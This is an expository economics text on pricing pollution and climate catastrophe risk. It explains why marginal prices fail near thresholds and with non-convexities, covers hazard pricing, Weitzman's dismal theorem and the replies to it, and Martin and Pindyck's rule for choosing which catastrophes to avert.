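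Multiplying price by quantity gives the wrong value when a change crosses a jump in damage. Cutting pollution from 110 units to 90 saves the $1 million fishery, but the marginal price is zero, so the method values the cut at zero. Adding one test unit at exactly 100 would give a price of $1 million per unit and value the same cut at $20 million. A test pulse of ten units would give a price of $100,000 per unit and a value of $2 million, so the estimate depends on the size of the pulse.

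For a pollutant that accumulates, the price before the threshold isn't quite zero if the world is going to cross it anyway, because each extra tonne brings the crossing forward. Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year and will cross in 25 years, losing $100 trillion at that date. At a 2 percent discount rate, that loss is worth about $61 trillion today, and having it a year earlier costs about $1.2 trillion more. Spread over 40 billion tonnes, that is about $30 a tonne. This price is the value of a short delay, assuming the crossing happens.

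A tax can still keep polluters below a known threshold, but the regulator has to base the rate on what they would pay to emit, not on marginal damage. If polluters would pay $700 to emit the 101st unit, a tax just above $700 stops them at 100. The rate would be the same for a fishery worth $10 million, because it doesn't depend on the size of the disaster. *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck, 2018) compares clean air to a depletable resource. If damage is nil until a threshold, each tonne uses up some of the remaining room, and the right price rises over time as the room runs out. The 2°C row in the table works partly in this way. Barrage and Nordhaus also calculated a 2020 price of $3,557 a tonne for a 1.5°C limit. It is so high because meeting the limit would take a collapse in output or an implausibly fast cut in emissions, and they treat the target as infeasible.

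Real thresholds are rarely as clean as the one in the fishery example. The best-studied case is probably the shallow lake, which can flip from clear to murky when farms and towns release too much phosphorus. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, combined the ecologists' model with a simple economic one. If x is the phosphorus in the algae and a is the amount flowing in, both in scaled units, then

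rate of change of x = a − bx + x²/(x² + 1)

The term bx is phosphorus leaving the water. The last term is phosphorus that the lake releases, which rises sharply in the middle range and causes the flip. Each community around the lake gains ln(a_i) from its own releases and loses cx² from murky water.

With b = 0.6 and c = 1, the best total inflow is 0.1. The lake turns murky at 0.1021, 2 percent higher, and won't clear again until the inflow falls to 0.0898. Two communities that each act in their own interest can end up in either of two stable outcomes. In one, the lake is clear, total inflow is 0.1012, and welfare is almost as high as it could be. In the other, the lake is murky, total inflow is 0.2108, and each community loses about as much welfare as if it had stayed at the best outcome but lost three quarters of its own inflow.

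The paper doesn't list the marginal damage in each case, but its equations give it. Added over both communities, it doubles from about 20 at the best outcome to about 40 at an inflow of 0.1012, which is little more than 1 percent higher. So the lake's price, unlike the fishery's, rises steeply before the jump. But in the murky state marginal damage is back down to about 19, so a regulator who arrived after the flip would calculate almost the same price as one managing the lake perfectly.

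### More than one local optimum

A marginal price leads to the best outcome if any outcome that no small change can improve is also the best overall. This holds when the set of possible outcomes is convex, meaning that any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible, and people's preferences are similarly well behaved. In 1972, William Baumol and David Bradford showed that strong enough pollution makes the set non-convex, and David Starrett reached a related result the same year.

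A standard illustration is a laundry next to a smoky power station. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town has ten workers. Each power station worker makes electricity worth $80 a day. Each laundry worker does $100 of washing a day in clean air, but the smoke reduces that by $10 for each worker at the power station.

| Workers in power | Workers in laundry | Value of the town's output |
|---|---|---|
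| 10 | 0 | $800 |
| 6 | 4 | $640 |
| 0 | 10 | $1,000 |

The correct marginal tax on each power worker is $10 for every laundry worker whose washing the smoke dirties. If everyone works in power, the tax is zero because there is no washing to spoil. A worker who left to open a laundry would do only $10 of washing in the smoke from the other nine, so nobody leaves. If everyone works in the laundry, the first to switch to power would owe $90 in tax on $80 of electricity, so nobody switches. The tax is correct in both cases, but it keeps the town in whichever one it starts in. The town's output is $800 when everyone works in power and $1,000 when everyone works in the laundry, but moving workers from power to laundry one at a time would first lower output to $640.

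Starrett argued that this problem is hard to avoid because total damage has a ceiling. A victim can lose only what it has, and a firm can shut down. However steeply the damage curve rises, it must eventually flatten, and marginal damage must fall to zero when nothing is left to harm. A price of zero can therefore mean either that an activity is harmless or that it has already done all the harm it can.

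Baumol and Oates (1988), in *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, add that in an economy where output is otherwise proportional to inputs, as in this town, even slight harm makes the set of possible outcomes non-convex. That doesn't always create a trap. If each power worker's smoke reduced a washer's output by $1 instead of $10, someone who left an all-power town could do $91 of washing, so workers would voluntarily move to the better outcome. With stronger harm, society may have to choose among several local optima. Taxes can change which outcome people reach but not the shape of the set, and Baumol and Oates warn that taxes can lead away from the best outcome.

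The lake can have two such peaks as well. If the communities care much less about clear water, so that c is 0.36 or lower, the murky lake is the better one. At c = 0.4, there is a peak on each side, and the clear lake is a little better. The tax that fits the murky peak is a little over a third of the tax that fits the clear one. A government that found the lake murky and set the tax to match the marginal damage it measured there would keep the lake murky.

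### Better taxes and what they require

Marginal taxes still work where the curves are smooth and net benefit has only one peak. Suppose damage is again ½kQ² and polluters first give up the units they value least. The first unit cut from 100 costs them almost nothing, and the cost per unit rises steadily to 20k when pollution is down to 20 and 25k when it reaches zero. Marginal cost equals marginal damage at 20 units, so that is the best level of pollution. Cutting to 20 costs 800k and avoids 4,800k of damage, a net gain of 4,000k.

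A tax of 20k per unit, the marginal damage at the best outcome, cuts pollution to 20 units. But multiplying 20k by the 80 units removed gives only a third of the damage avoided. The right tax rate can therefore be a poor measure of the whole programme's value. A tax at the starting price of 100k would end all pollution, including units worth more to their users than the harm they do, and the net gain would fall to 3,750k.

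To set the 20k in advance, the government has to know the damage curve and the polluters' costs, since the best outcome depends on both.

The other option is a tax whose rate rises with total pollution, at k times Q. The government then needs to know the whole damage curve but not the polluters' costs, because polluters who expect a total of 20 units face a rate of 20k and emit 20 units in total. The government must announce the schedule beforehand. If it instead reset the tax each year to last year's marginal damage, it would charge 100k, pollution would fall to zero, the tax would then drop to zero, and all 100 units would return.

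Pindyck proposes an average price for one specified large change. He asked climate scientists and economists how likely various losses of output were, and how far emissions growth would have to fall to rule out a loss of 20 percent or more in fifty years. He then divided the present value of the avoided losses by the discounted total of the emissions cuts. Most experts' answers implied between $80 and $300 a tonne, while the US government's figure at the time was about $40.

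An average price is calculated from the total for a particular change, so it gives the right total for that change. In the example above, it would be 4,800k divided by 80, or 60k. But 60k would be a bad tax, because it too would end all pollution, and a poor estimate of the value of a cut of any other size. An average price is better suited to deciding on the whole programme than on the next tonne. Pindyck's figures also rest on judgement. About 9 percent of the 6,833 people he contacted gave usable replies, and he declines to offer a single number.

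Even a well-chosen constant tax may fail where the damage curve includes a flip. Mäler and colleagues found that such a tax can bring the lake to its best long-run state if few communities share it, but is not guaranteed to if many do. *On the Optimal Taxation of Common-Pool Resources* (Kossioris, Plexousakis and colleagues, 2010) therefore studies a tax that changes with the state of the lake. To use this tax, a regulator would have to know the lake's current state, how it behaves on both sides of the flip and how its users will respond.

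In *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (1971), Baumol and Oates observed that taxes equal to marginal damage had rarely proved feasible because nobody could measure the damage. They proposed starting from a standard of environmental quality instead. When total value has several peaks, even a perfect measure of marginal damage at the current peak is not enough. The government has to compare the total value at each peak, which requires knowing far more than most regulators do.

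## Pricing a small change in the probability of catastrophe

Nobody knows exactly where the climate's thresholds are, which makes them easier to price. When the threshold for the $1 million fishery was known, the marginal price was zero on both sides of it. Now suppose the regulator knows only that the threshold lies between 50 and 150 units of pollution, with each level equally likely. Before pollution reaches 50, each unit in that range has a 1 in 100 chance of being the one that destroys the fishery, so its expected damage is $10,000. Actual damage still jumps at the threshold, but expected damage rises by the same $10,000 with each unit across the range, and the regulator can use that amount as the price.

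Defenders of marginal pricing can apply the same idea to any catastrophe. The catastrophe may be far too large for a straight-line approximation, but one tonne of carbon dioxide barely changes its probability. If a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, an activity that raises its probability by one in a billion does $1 million of expected harm, and one that raises it by two in a billion does $2 million. This is the best reply to the case against marginal pricing, because defenders can accept that the catastrophe is non-marginal and still put a price on the tonne.

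### What goes into the price

Let x be total emissions and p(x) the probability of a catastrophe. Write B(x) for society's welfare if the catastrophe doesn't happen and A(x) for its welfare if it does. Expected welfare is

(1 − p)B + pA

and one more tonne lowers it by

−(1 − p)B′ − pA′ + p′(B − A)

Dividing this by u′(c₀), the value of an extra dollar today, gives a price. Emissions make life a little worse with or without the catastrophe, so B′ and A′ are negative and the terms containing them are ordinary marginal damage. The remaining term is the rise in the probability of catastrophe per tonne multiplied by the whole drop in welfare from B to A.

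That drop in welfare is too large to measure with marginal prices. The analyst has to calculate welfare with and without the catastrophe, as Dietz and Hepburn recommend for large projects. With log utility, valuing a 99 percent loss of consumption at marginal prices would understate the harm from each one-in-a-billion rise in its probability by a factor of almost five. The reply therefore still depends on non-marginal analysis to calculate the price of a small change in probability.

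Real catastrophes have no fixed date, so climate economists work with a hazard, the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard is H(P) when the air holds P tonnes of carbon dioxide. One more tonne in the air raises the chance of catastrophe during a short interval dt by H′(P)dt. If V_B and V_A are total discounted wellbeing from that moment on, without and with the catastrophe having struck, the expected loss is H′(P)(V_B − V_A)dt. Adding these losses over all future dates gives

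hazard price = (1/u′(c₀)) ∫ e^(−(δ + φ + H)t) H′(P)(V_B − V_A) dt

Here δ is the utility discount rate and φ is the rate at which carbon dioxide leaves the air. The formula is for a steady hazard; if H changes over time, its running total replaces Ht. The full price of a tonne is the amount from this formula plus the conventional marginal damage.

The discount rate includes the hazard because a tonne can only cause a catastrophe that hasn't already happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion a year forever, and that a dollar is worth the same before and after it. Let δ be 1 percent and φ 0.5 percent, and let each billion tonnes in the air add 0.001 percentage points to the yearly hazard. The welfare gap V_B − V_A is then $10 trillion divided by δ + H.

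| Yearly hazard from all causes | Welfare gap | Hazard price per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Almost zero | $1,000 trillion | $667 |
| 2% | $333 trillion | $95 |
| 10% | $91 trillion | $8 |

A tonne adds the same amount to the hazard in each row, yet the price is lowest where the hazard is highest. A world that will probably suffer the catastrophe within ten years isn't much better off than one that already has, so there is less left to protect. The murky lake had the same problem, since its price was modest after the damage was done. A programme that cut the hazard from 10 percent to almost nothing would raise the price from $8 to $667 along the way, so none of the prices in that range could value the programme alone.

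The hazard price is also zero if emissions do not affect the hazard, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Zero is the correct tax in that case, since cutting emissions would not reduce the hazard, but it means that the price does not measure the size of the danger.

### Prices from the climate models

In *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth*, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (2015) put a hazard of this kind into a growth model of the world economy. Their catastrophe permanently cuts productivity (output from given inputs) by 20 percent. The yearly hazard starts at 2.5 percent and reaches 6.7 percent if the carbon in the air doubles, which shortens the average wait from 40 years to 15. They joined those two points with a straight line and with a quadratic curve, and for each they calculated the carbon price that the economy should settle at before the catastrophe strikes.

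| Part of the price, per tonne of carbon dioxide | Tipping ignored | Straight hazard curve | Quadratic hazard curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional marginal damage | $15 | $4 | $6 |
| Higher chance of catastrophe | – | $35 | $52 |
| More damage after the catastrophe | – | $15 | $14 |
| Total (parts may not add up because of rounding) | $15 | $55 | $71 |

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw call the $52 the "risk-averting" part and the $14 the "raising-the-stakes" part. These parts correspond to the terms p′(B − A) and −pA′ in the one-period formula. Conventional damage falls from $15 to $6 mostly because the model now counts it only until the catastrophe and includes later damage in the raising-the-stakes part. A model with smooth damages leaves out the risk-averting part, which is almost three quarters of the $71.

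The price depends as much on the type of catastrophe as on its size. If the catastrophe destroys 20 percent of the world's capital instead of 20 percent of its productivity, the price is about $19, because people can rebuild. If it makes the climate more sensitive, so that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air warms the planet by 4°C instead of 3°C, the price is about $27, and $20 of that comes from raising the stakes. Halving the productivity loss to 10 percent lowers the price to $30 or $42, depending on the hazard curve.

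Halving the hazard at every level of carbon raises the price, slightly on the quadratic curve ($71 to $73) and a lot on the straight one ($55 to $77). Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw assume a hazard so high that, even if it stayed at its starting level, the catastrophe would have a 71 percent chance of arriving within fifty years. As in the invented example, a lower hazard leaves more of the future worth protecting. They describe their calculations as illustrative, and the $71 is best read as the price in a world where disaster is nearly inevitable, which may not be true of ours.

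A carbon price is only part of the best response in their model. The world should also hold 23 to 30 percent more capital than it would if it ignored the threat, so that people have something to fall back on. If the hazard were constant, saving more would be the only response. In a column for VoxEU, the two economists concluded that for shocks like these "marginal cost-benefit analysis will not suffice", though their alternative is still a price per tonne.

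*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) adds learning. The policymaker doesn't know where the threshold is, but learns a little more each year from how the climate responds. If the world reaches a new temperature and nothing tips, that temperature must be safe, so only warming beyond the previous record carries a risk. In the fishery example, suppose pollution has reached 100 units without a collapse. The threshold must then lie between 100 and 150. Emitting 100 units again next year carries no risk, but the 101st unit has a one in fifty chance of destroying the fishery, so its price is $20,000 instead of $10,000. If pollution reaches 149 units and the fishery survives, the next unit costs the full $1 million.

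The price of a unit therefore depends on the highest level pollution has ever reached, as well as on today's level. Surviving that peak is good evidence that it was safe only if collapse would promptly follow crossing the threshold. If the system responds slowly, the evidence is much weaker. In Lemoine and Traeger's simulations, the possibility of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grows over time, and lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. In an earlier version of the paper, it raised the near-term tax by up to 45 percent.

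Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, reviews a family of models, built on DICE, in which the chance of tipping in any period is

1 − e^(−λ(T − T₀))

for any temperature T above a safe level T₀, where λ sets how fast the danger grows. The tipping is abrupt, but its probability has no jumps. The carbon price in these models is well above the DICE price until the event happens. Then it drops at once, because there is nothing left to prevent, even if the damage takes many years to build up. With several tipping points, crossing one can instead push the price up by making the others more likely. Cai and two co-authors found in 2016 that five interacting tipping points raised the initial price nearly eightfold.

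Other estimates are far smaller. *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021) combined published models of eight tipping points, including thawing permafrost, methane from the sea bed and the collapse of ice sheets. Together these raised the social cost of carbon by about 25 percent, from $52 to $65. Across runs that varied all the uncertain inputs, the average increase was 43 percent, and about one run in ten at least doubled the social cost of carbon. With η at 2, the average increase was 58 percent but the median was only 22 percent, so a few very bad runs accounted for most of the average increase.

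The gap between 25 percent and eightfold comes largely from how the modellers defined a catastrophe. Dietz and colleagues object to stylised disasters, such as an arbitrary cut in world output, and use only tipping points for which someone has modelled the physics. Several of these are slow, and the models often include few of their costs. Dieback of the Amazon rainforest adds just 0.1 percent to the price because the model includes only the cost of the carbon that the dying trees release. Interactions between tipping points made no difference overall because the harmful ones offset the helpful ones. In 2022 Dietz and colleagues answered a critical letter by calling their estimates a "probable lower bound".

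The 25 percent is the better-supported figure for those eight processes, but it is weak evidence about a sudden collapse in productivity, which van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw simply assumed. The hazard formula is sound in either case, but it requires estimates of the slope of the hazard and the size of the welfare gap, and for the worst outcomes both are close to guesses.

### When the change in probability is large

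Expected utility is an average weighted by probability, so it falls in exact proportion to p. Willingness to pay, the most that someone would give up to obtain a change, does not. Take a person with log utility who lives for a single period and has a probability p of losing half of their consumption c. Their expected utility is

(1 − p) ln c + p ln(c/2) = ln c − p ln 2

If they pay a share w of their consumption to remove the risk, they have ln(c(1 − w)) for certain. The two are equal when

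w = 1 − 2^(−p)

For a very small p, this is about p ln 2, or 0.69p, which is the marginal rate. For a 99 percent loss, the same calculation gives w = 1 − 100^(−p) and a marginal rate of about 4.6p.

| Probability removed | Half of consumption lost: marginal rate | Half of consumption lost: true payment | 99% lost: marginal rate | 99% lost: true payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.69% | 0.69% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
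| 10% | 6.9% | 6.7% | 46% | 37% |
| 50% | 35% | 29% | 230% | 90% |
| 100% | 69% | 50% | 461% | 99% |

Someone who is certain to lose half their consumption would pay up to half to prevent it. At the marginal rate, the price would be 69 percent of their consumption, which is more than they would lose. The price is too high because the marginal rate ignores that each dollar the person pays hurts more than the one before.

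The marginal rate understates the gift a person would need to accept a probability p of losing half their consumption. That gift is 2^p − 1 times their consumption, or 7.2 percent of it for a 10 percent risk. For tiny risks, the gift, the payment to avoid the risk and the marginal rate are nearly equal, so one price can stand for all three. For a certain loss, the gift is 100 percent of consumption, the payment is 50 percent and the marginal rate is 69 percent. The dollar value of Dietz and Hepburn's climate project was ambiguous in a similar way.

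The error from using the marginal rate depends on the probability multiplied by the welfare loss, so a small probability isn't enough to make the rate accurate. At a probability of 10 percent, the marginal rate overstates the payment by about 3 percent when the catastrophe destroys half of consumption, and by 25 percent when it destroys 99 percent. A one-in-a-billion change in probability is marginal for a $1,000 trillion catastrophe, but if the possible welfare loss has no limit, there may be no probability low enough.

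### Weitzman's infinite price

Martin Weitzman made this problem famous with what he called the "dismal theorem". Weitzman (2013), in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, derives it from a model with only two periods. People consume C₀ now and an uncertain amount C later, and β is the weight on future wellbeing. Cutting emissions by one tonne raises later consumption by a small fraction k, whatever C turns out to be. So the tonne adds kC to consumption, and each unit added is worth u′(C). The social cost of carbon is

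βk × E[C u′(C)] / u′(C₀)

With the isoelastic utility function, C u′(C) equals C^(1−η). Now suppose that C is C_n in normal times and C_b in a catastrophe, which has probability p. The price becomes

βk C₀^η × [(1 − p) C_n^(1−η) + p C_b^(1−η)]

If η is 1, both powers equal 1 and the catastrophe drops out of the formula. People in a ruined world value each extra unit more, but the tonne gives them proportionally fewer units, and the two effects cancel. An analyst who uses log utility, as the British Treasury's guidance does, would therefore get the same price from this model with or without the catastrophe. If η is above 1, C_b^(1−η) grows without limit as C_b approaches zero.

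A worse catastrophe is presumably also less likely, so the price depends on whether the probability p falls faster than C_b^(1−η) grows. Weitzman measures severity by x = −ln C_b, so C_b^(1−η) equals e^((η−1)x), which grows exponentially with x. If p falls faster than exponentially as x rises, the price stays finite. But if p has a fat tail, meaning here that it falls only like a power of x, such as 1/x², the exponential growth eventually outpaces the fall in p and the price goes to infinity.

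The rows below illustrate this with invented numbers. Each describes a separate world with one possible catastrophe. Normal consumption is 1, η is 2, and prices are multiples of the price with no catastrophe. In the fat-tailed case, p is proportional to 1/x². In the other case, p is the square of the share of consumption left, so p falls quickly enough to keep the price finite.

| Consumption left after the catastrophe | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: price | Fast-falling tail: probability | Fast-falling tail: price |
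|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.09 | 1% | 1.09 |
| 1% | 0.25% | 1.25 | 0.01% | 1.01 |
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 7.25 | 0.000001% | 1.00 |
| 0.000001% | 0.016% | 15,626 | practically zero | 1.00 |

In the bottom row, the consumption of someone who started at $20,000 a year falls to a fiftieth of a cent. Nobody could survive on that, or on the $2 a year in the row above. The explosion comes from consumption levels too low for the utility function to describe anyone.

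Weitzman also rejects the infinity as "an absurd result", since no society would give everything it has to avoid one tonne of carbon dioxide. He concludes that something must be badly wrong with the model. The tail may not be fat in the way the result requires, the utility function may not apply near zero consumption, or the worst catastrophes may be so far in the future that discounting limits their effect on the result. Expected utility may also be the wrong tool for such an extreme problem.

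An analyst can always get a finite price by ignoring outcomes beyond some level of severity, but with a fat tail the price depends on the cutoff. In the example, a cutoff at 1 percent of consumption gives 1.25, and a cutoff at 0.01 percent gives 7.25. Weitzman therefore treats the theorem as a "warning flag" that anyone pricing a possible catastrophe has to examine the tail closely, even though "we know hardly anything about extreme tail probabilities".

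Weitzman made the case for fat tails in the original version of the theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argues that a limited number of observations cannot establish how widely outcomes vary, and that averaging over the possible spreads produces a fatter tail than any one of them would. He combined 22 studies of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and found roughly a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for greenhouse gases from thawing soils, he raised those thresholds to 10°C and 20°C for the same probabilities, and called these new figures "wildly uncertain".

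Climate scientists have since narrowed the range. Cai notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put it at 2.5 to 4°C in 2021, compared with the 2 to 4.5°C that Weitzman used. But both ranges are meant to cover only about two thirds of the probability, and neither determines how quickly the probability declines outside it.

In Weitzman's model, cutting a tonne of emissions makes the catastrophe a little milder but doesn't change its probability. A hazard price is based on a change in that probability. The welfare gap used to calculate it also grows without limit as C_b approaches zero, and when η is 2 it grows as fast as the corresponding term in Weitzman's model. The hazard price is therefore infinite too if each tonne's effect on the probability shrinks only as a power of x.

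### An infinite price for a modest purchase

In *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, Horowitz and Lange (2014) answer Weitzman's 2009 version by arguing that an infinite price at the margin doesn't imply infinite spending. In that version, people move a tiny, fixed amount of consumption to the future, and the price can be infinite even with log utility because the amount doesn't shrink when the recipients are poor.

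Suppose people consume 1 today and will consume 1 later, except that with a probability of 1 percent they will have nothing. They have log utility and give both periods equal weight. The first grain they put into storage is infinitely valuable, because it may go to someone with nothing at all. Once the store holds something, nobody can end up with nothing, and the infinity disappears. The best amount to store, a, balances the cost today against the expected benefit later:

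1/(1 − a) = 0.99/(1 + a) + 0.01/a

Comparing total welfare at each level of saving shows that the best amount to save is 6.8 percent of today's consumption, or 0.07 percent if the probability is one in a million. The marginal price is infinite in both cases, so it can't show that the first danger calls for about a hundred times as much saving as the second.

The example assumes that somebody will be there to open the store. McKitrick, in *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, imagines people who expect an asteroid to kill everyone and buy insurance for the generation living after the impact. He argues that the insurance is worth nothing because nobody would be left to collect it, whereas the theorem would make it infinitely valuable. He's right about the insurance, but his argument doesn't apply to a rocket that deflects the asteroid, because the rocket changes the probability of the disaster,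 while the insurance only tries to make it milder.

McKitrick also calculates finite prices from a version of Weitzman's model in which every loss up to a limit is equally likely. With η at 2 and a maximum loss of 95 percent, a guaranteed dollar in two centuries is worth about 13 cents today. When he raises the maximum to 100 percent, the price is infinite again. He dismisses that case on the grounds that no insurance market could exist in it, so his prices are finite because he has excluded the outcomes that make them infinite.

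Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts Horowitz and Lange's mathematics but objects to the guaranteed store, because climate policy can't deliver a sure amount of consumption to people in the future. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that a catastrophe remains possible under a wide range of policies, and spending more only makes it less likely. Depending on how strongly spending thins the tail, the benefit of spending a little more could be finite at every level, infinite until spending reaches some minimum, or infinite at every level. Horowitz and Lange's reply works if the benefit is infinite only below a minimum, since the best policy is then to spend at least that much, but it doesn't help if the benefit is infinite at every level.

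Millner works out when that happens. Suppose that at high temperatures T, damage grows like T^γ, so consumption shrinks like T^(−γ). With η above 1, the loss of utility then grows like T^(γ(η−1)). If the probability density of warming falls like T^(−m), expected utility is a sum of terms of size T^(γ(η−1)−m), and the sum is finite only if

m > 1 + γ(η − 1)

A simple model of climate feedbacks gives m = 2. With DICE's damage curve, where γ = 2, expected utility is then finite if η is below 1.5, as all three of EPA's values are. Weitzman preferred a much steeper curve, with γ at about 6.7, which requires η to be below 1.15. Two of EPA's three values, including the central one, are above that limit. Whether expected utility is finite can therefore depend on how steeply damage rises at temperatures no human society has experienced.

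Physics may rule out the infinite tail in temperature. An extremely sensitive climate would also take extremely long to finish warming, so in Millner's simple model temperature has an upper limit at any given date. He thinks the theorem still matters. The usual damage curves implausibly leave people with something to consume even when it is hot enough to boil blood. If consumption instead reaches zero at some finite temperature, and the planet has any chance of getting that hot, expected utility is minus infinity whenever η is 1 or more.

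This exchange leaves the utility function as the weak point, and Millner proposes replacing it with

U(c) = ζ(ν + c/η)^(1−η)

where ζ is a scaling constant. If ν is zero, this is the usual isoelastic function. If ν is positive, it works like a small cushion that no catastrophe can take away, so utility has a floor and the value of an extra dollar stays finite even for someone with nothing. The price is then always finite, but it can depend enormously on the cushion. In an example with a fat tail and η at 4, the value today of a sure unit of future consumption changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1. Above 1, the choice of ν hardly matters.

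Millner argues that any floor, however low, is enough to solve the problem when choosing between policies. He relies on a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky, which says that if utility is bounded, sufficiently unlikely events can't change which of two policies is better. But the level of the floor determines which events are unlikely enough to ignore. If losing everything is a million times as bad as some ordinary loss, a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything is as bad as suffering the ordinary loss for certain, so an analyst can't leave it out.

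In 2009, Weitzman closed his model by putting a value on avoiding the end of civilisation, much as regulators put a value on preventing one death. He expected that value to be very large, and the model's results depend heavily on it. Economists could try to estimate it from surveys or past spending. William Nordhaus inferred from low spending on asteroid defence that people would not pay much to avoid a catastrophe. Millner replies that society's valuation can depend mostly on its most risk-averse members, even if they are a tiny share of the population, and a small sample will probably miss them. In one of his examples, society's total utility has no lower bound even though every individual's utility does.

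## Why separately priced risks do not add up

Economists who price a climate catastrophe usually treat it as the only disaster the world faces. Martin and Pindyck (2015) object in *Averting Catastrophes* that pandemics, nuclear terrorism and other disasters could strike too, and that the value of removing one large danger depends on which others remain. An analyst who prices each danger separately therefore can't add the prices up, and may choose the wrong projects by comparing each price with the cost of removing that danger.

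### Two catastrophes that halve consumption

Martin and Pindyck's simplest example has two equally weighted periods, today and a later date. Consumption today is 1. Two catastrophes will certainly strike before the later date unless people avert them, and each one halves consumption. Later consumption is 1 if people avert both, 0.5 if they avert one and 0.25 if they avert neither. With η = 2, the utility of consuming c is −1/c, so total welfare is −2, −3 or −5, respectively.

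Martin and Pindyck express willingness to pay as a share w of consumption in both periods. Giving up that share divides each welfare total by 1 − w. Averting one catastrophe while the other remains is worth the w that solves 3/(1 − w) = 5, which is 40 percent. If there were only one catastrophe, the equation would be 2/(1 − w) = 3, and averting it would be worth 33 percent. The other catastrophe raises the value because it makes people poorer at the later date, so each unit of consumption saved does them more good.

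Averting either catastrophe alone is worth 40 percent of what people have, but averting both is worth 60 percent, which is 20 points less than the sum. Most of this gap arises because people who have paid 40 percent to avert one catastrophe have only 60 percent left, and 40 percent of that is 24, which would bring the total to 64. The other four points arise because the remaining catastrophe is now the only one, so averting it is worth 33 percent of what people have left instead of 40.

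Suppose that averting either catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption. Each project passes its own cost-benefit test, since people would give up as much as 40 percent to avert one catastrophe alone. But welfare is −5 with neither project, −4.62 with one and −4.73 with both, so the best choice is to avert one catastrophe and accept the other. These figures assume that the second payment is 35 percent of what remains after the first. If each payment instead took 35 percent of the original consumption, people who paid for both would keep 30 percent, and welfare would be −6.67, worse than doing nothing.

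### The selection rule

In the full model, each type of catastrophe has a constant hazard, can strike repeatedly, and permanently destroys a random fraction of consumption each time. Project i is worth a share w_i of consumption and costs a share τ_i, both permanent. Martin and Pindyck convert these shares into units of utility:

B_i = (1 − w_i)^(1−η) − 1 and K_i = (1 − τ_i)^(1−η) − 1

For η above 1, the best set of projects is the one with the highest score, where

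score = (1 + the sum of the B_i) / (the product of the (1 + K_i))

and doing nothing scores 1. Benefits add while costs multiply, so each extra project has to clear a higher bar. If society is already going to avert danger 1, it should also avert danger 2 only if

B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁

The benefits add because of how the dangers enter welfare, which in this model is a negative constant divided by

R − a₁ − a₂ − a₃ − …

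Here R = δ + (η − 1)g, which depends only on discounting and growth, and a_i measures how frequent and severe catastrophe i is. Averting catastrophe i removes a_i, so B_i equals a_i divided by the whole expression. More background risk shrinks the expression, which raises every B_i.

In this model, the bar is higher only because danger 1 is gone. Martin and Pindyck attribute the higher bar to the first payment, which leaves people poorer and makes the next payment hurt more. But being poorer also makes protection more valuable, and the two effects cancel, which is why K₁ does not appear in the condition. With log utility, background risk doesn't change willingness to pay, so the ordinary test of each project on its own gives the right answer.

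One of their examples has three dangers, A, B and C, with η set to 2. Averting A is worth 50 percent of consumption and costs 33 percent. Averting B or C is worth 37.5 percent each and costs 20 percent each.

| Dangers averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| B only | 1.28 |
| A only | 1.33 |
| A, B and C | 1.37 |
| A and B | 1.39 |
| B and C | 1.41 |

A is the most valuable project and the best one to do alone, yet the best plan leaves it out. With B and C already averted, adding A raises the numerator by 45 percent and the denominator by 50 percent, so the fraction falls. Someone who started with A and kept adding projects while the score rose would stop at A and B. In general, the evaluator has to compare whole sets of projects, and with seven dangers there are 128 possible sets.

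Size matters here, as it does for a single large project. In the 2014 working-paper version of *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck note that society should avert all three dangers in this example if all the costs and benefits were small enough. They also drew random costs and benefits of up to 50 percent for eight catastrophes. Testing each project separately chose the right set only for η up to about 1.1, but after they divided every cost and benefit by ten, it did so for η up to about 2.2.

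Small projects still interact if there are enough of them. Suppose there are many identical dangers, and averting each one costs 1.5 percent of consumption and brings a benefit worth 2 percent. With η at 2, society should avert only about 17 of them, and with η at 4, only 6.

### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck then applied the rule to rough estimates for seven catastrophes, converting deaths into equivalent losses of consumption. Each "worth" column below gives the willingness to pay to avert one catastrophe while the other six remain.

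| Catastrophe | Cost | Worth, η = 2 | Avert? | Worth, η = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

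Every project passes its own test at both values of η, but the best plan never includes all seven. At η = 2, the separate values sum to 46 percent of consumption, while averting all seven catastrophes together is worth 34 percent. At η = 4, the separate values sum to 91 percent, while averting all seven is worth less than half of consumption. The best plan adds climate at the higher η because a high η gives severe losses much more weight, and the assumed climate catastrophe is rare but severe, striking about once in 250 years and destroying 20 percent of consumption on average.

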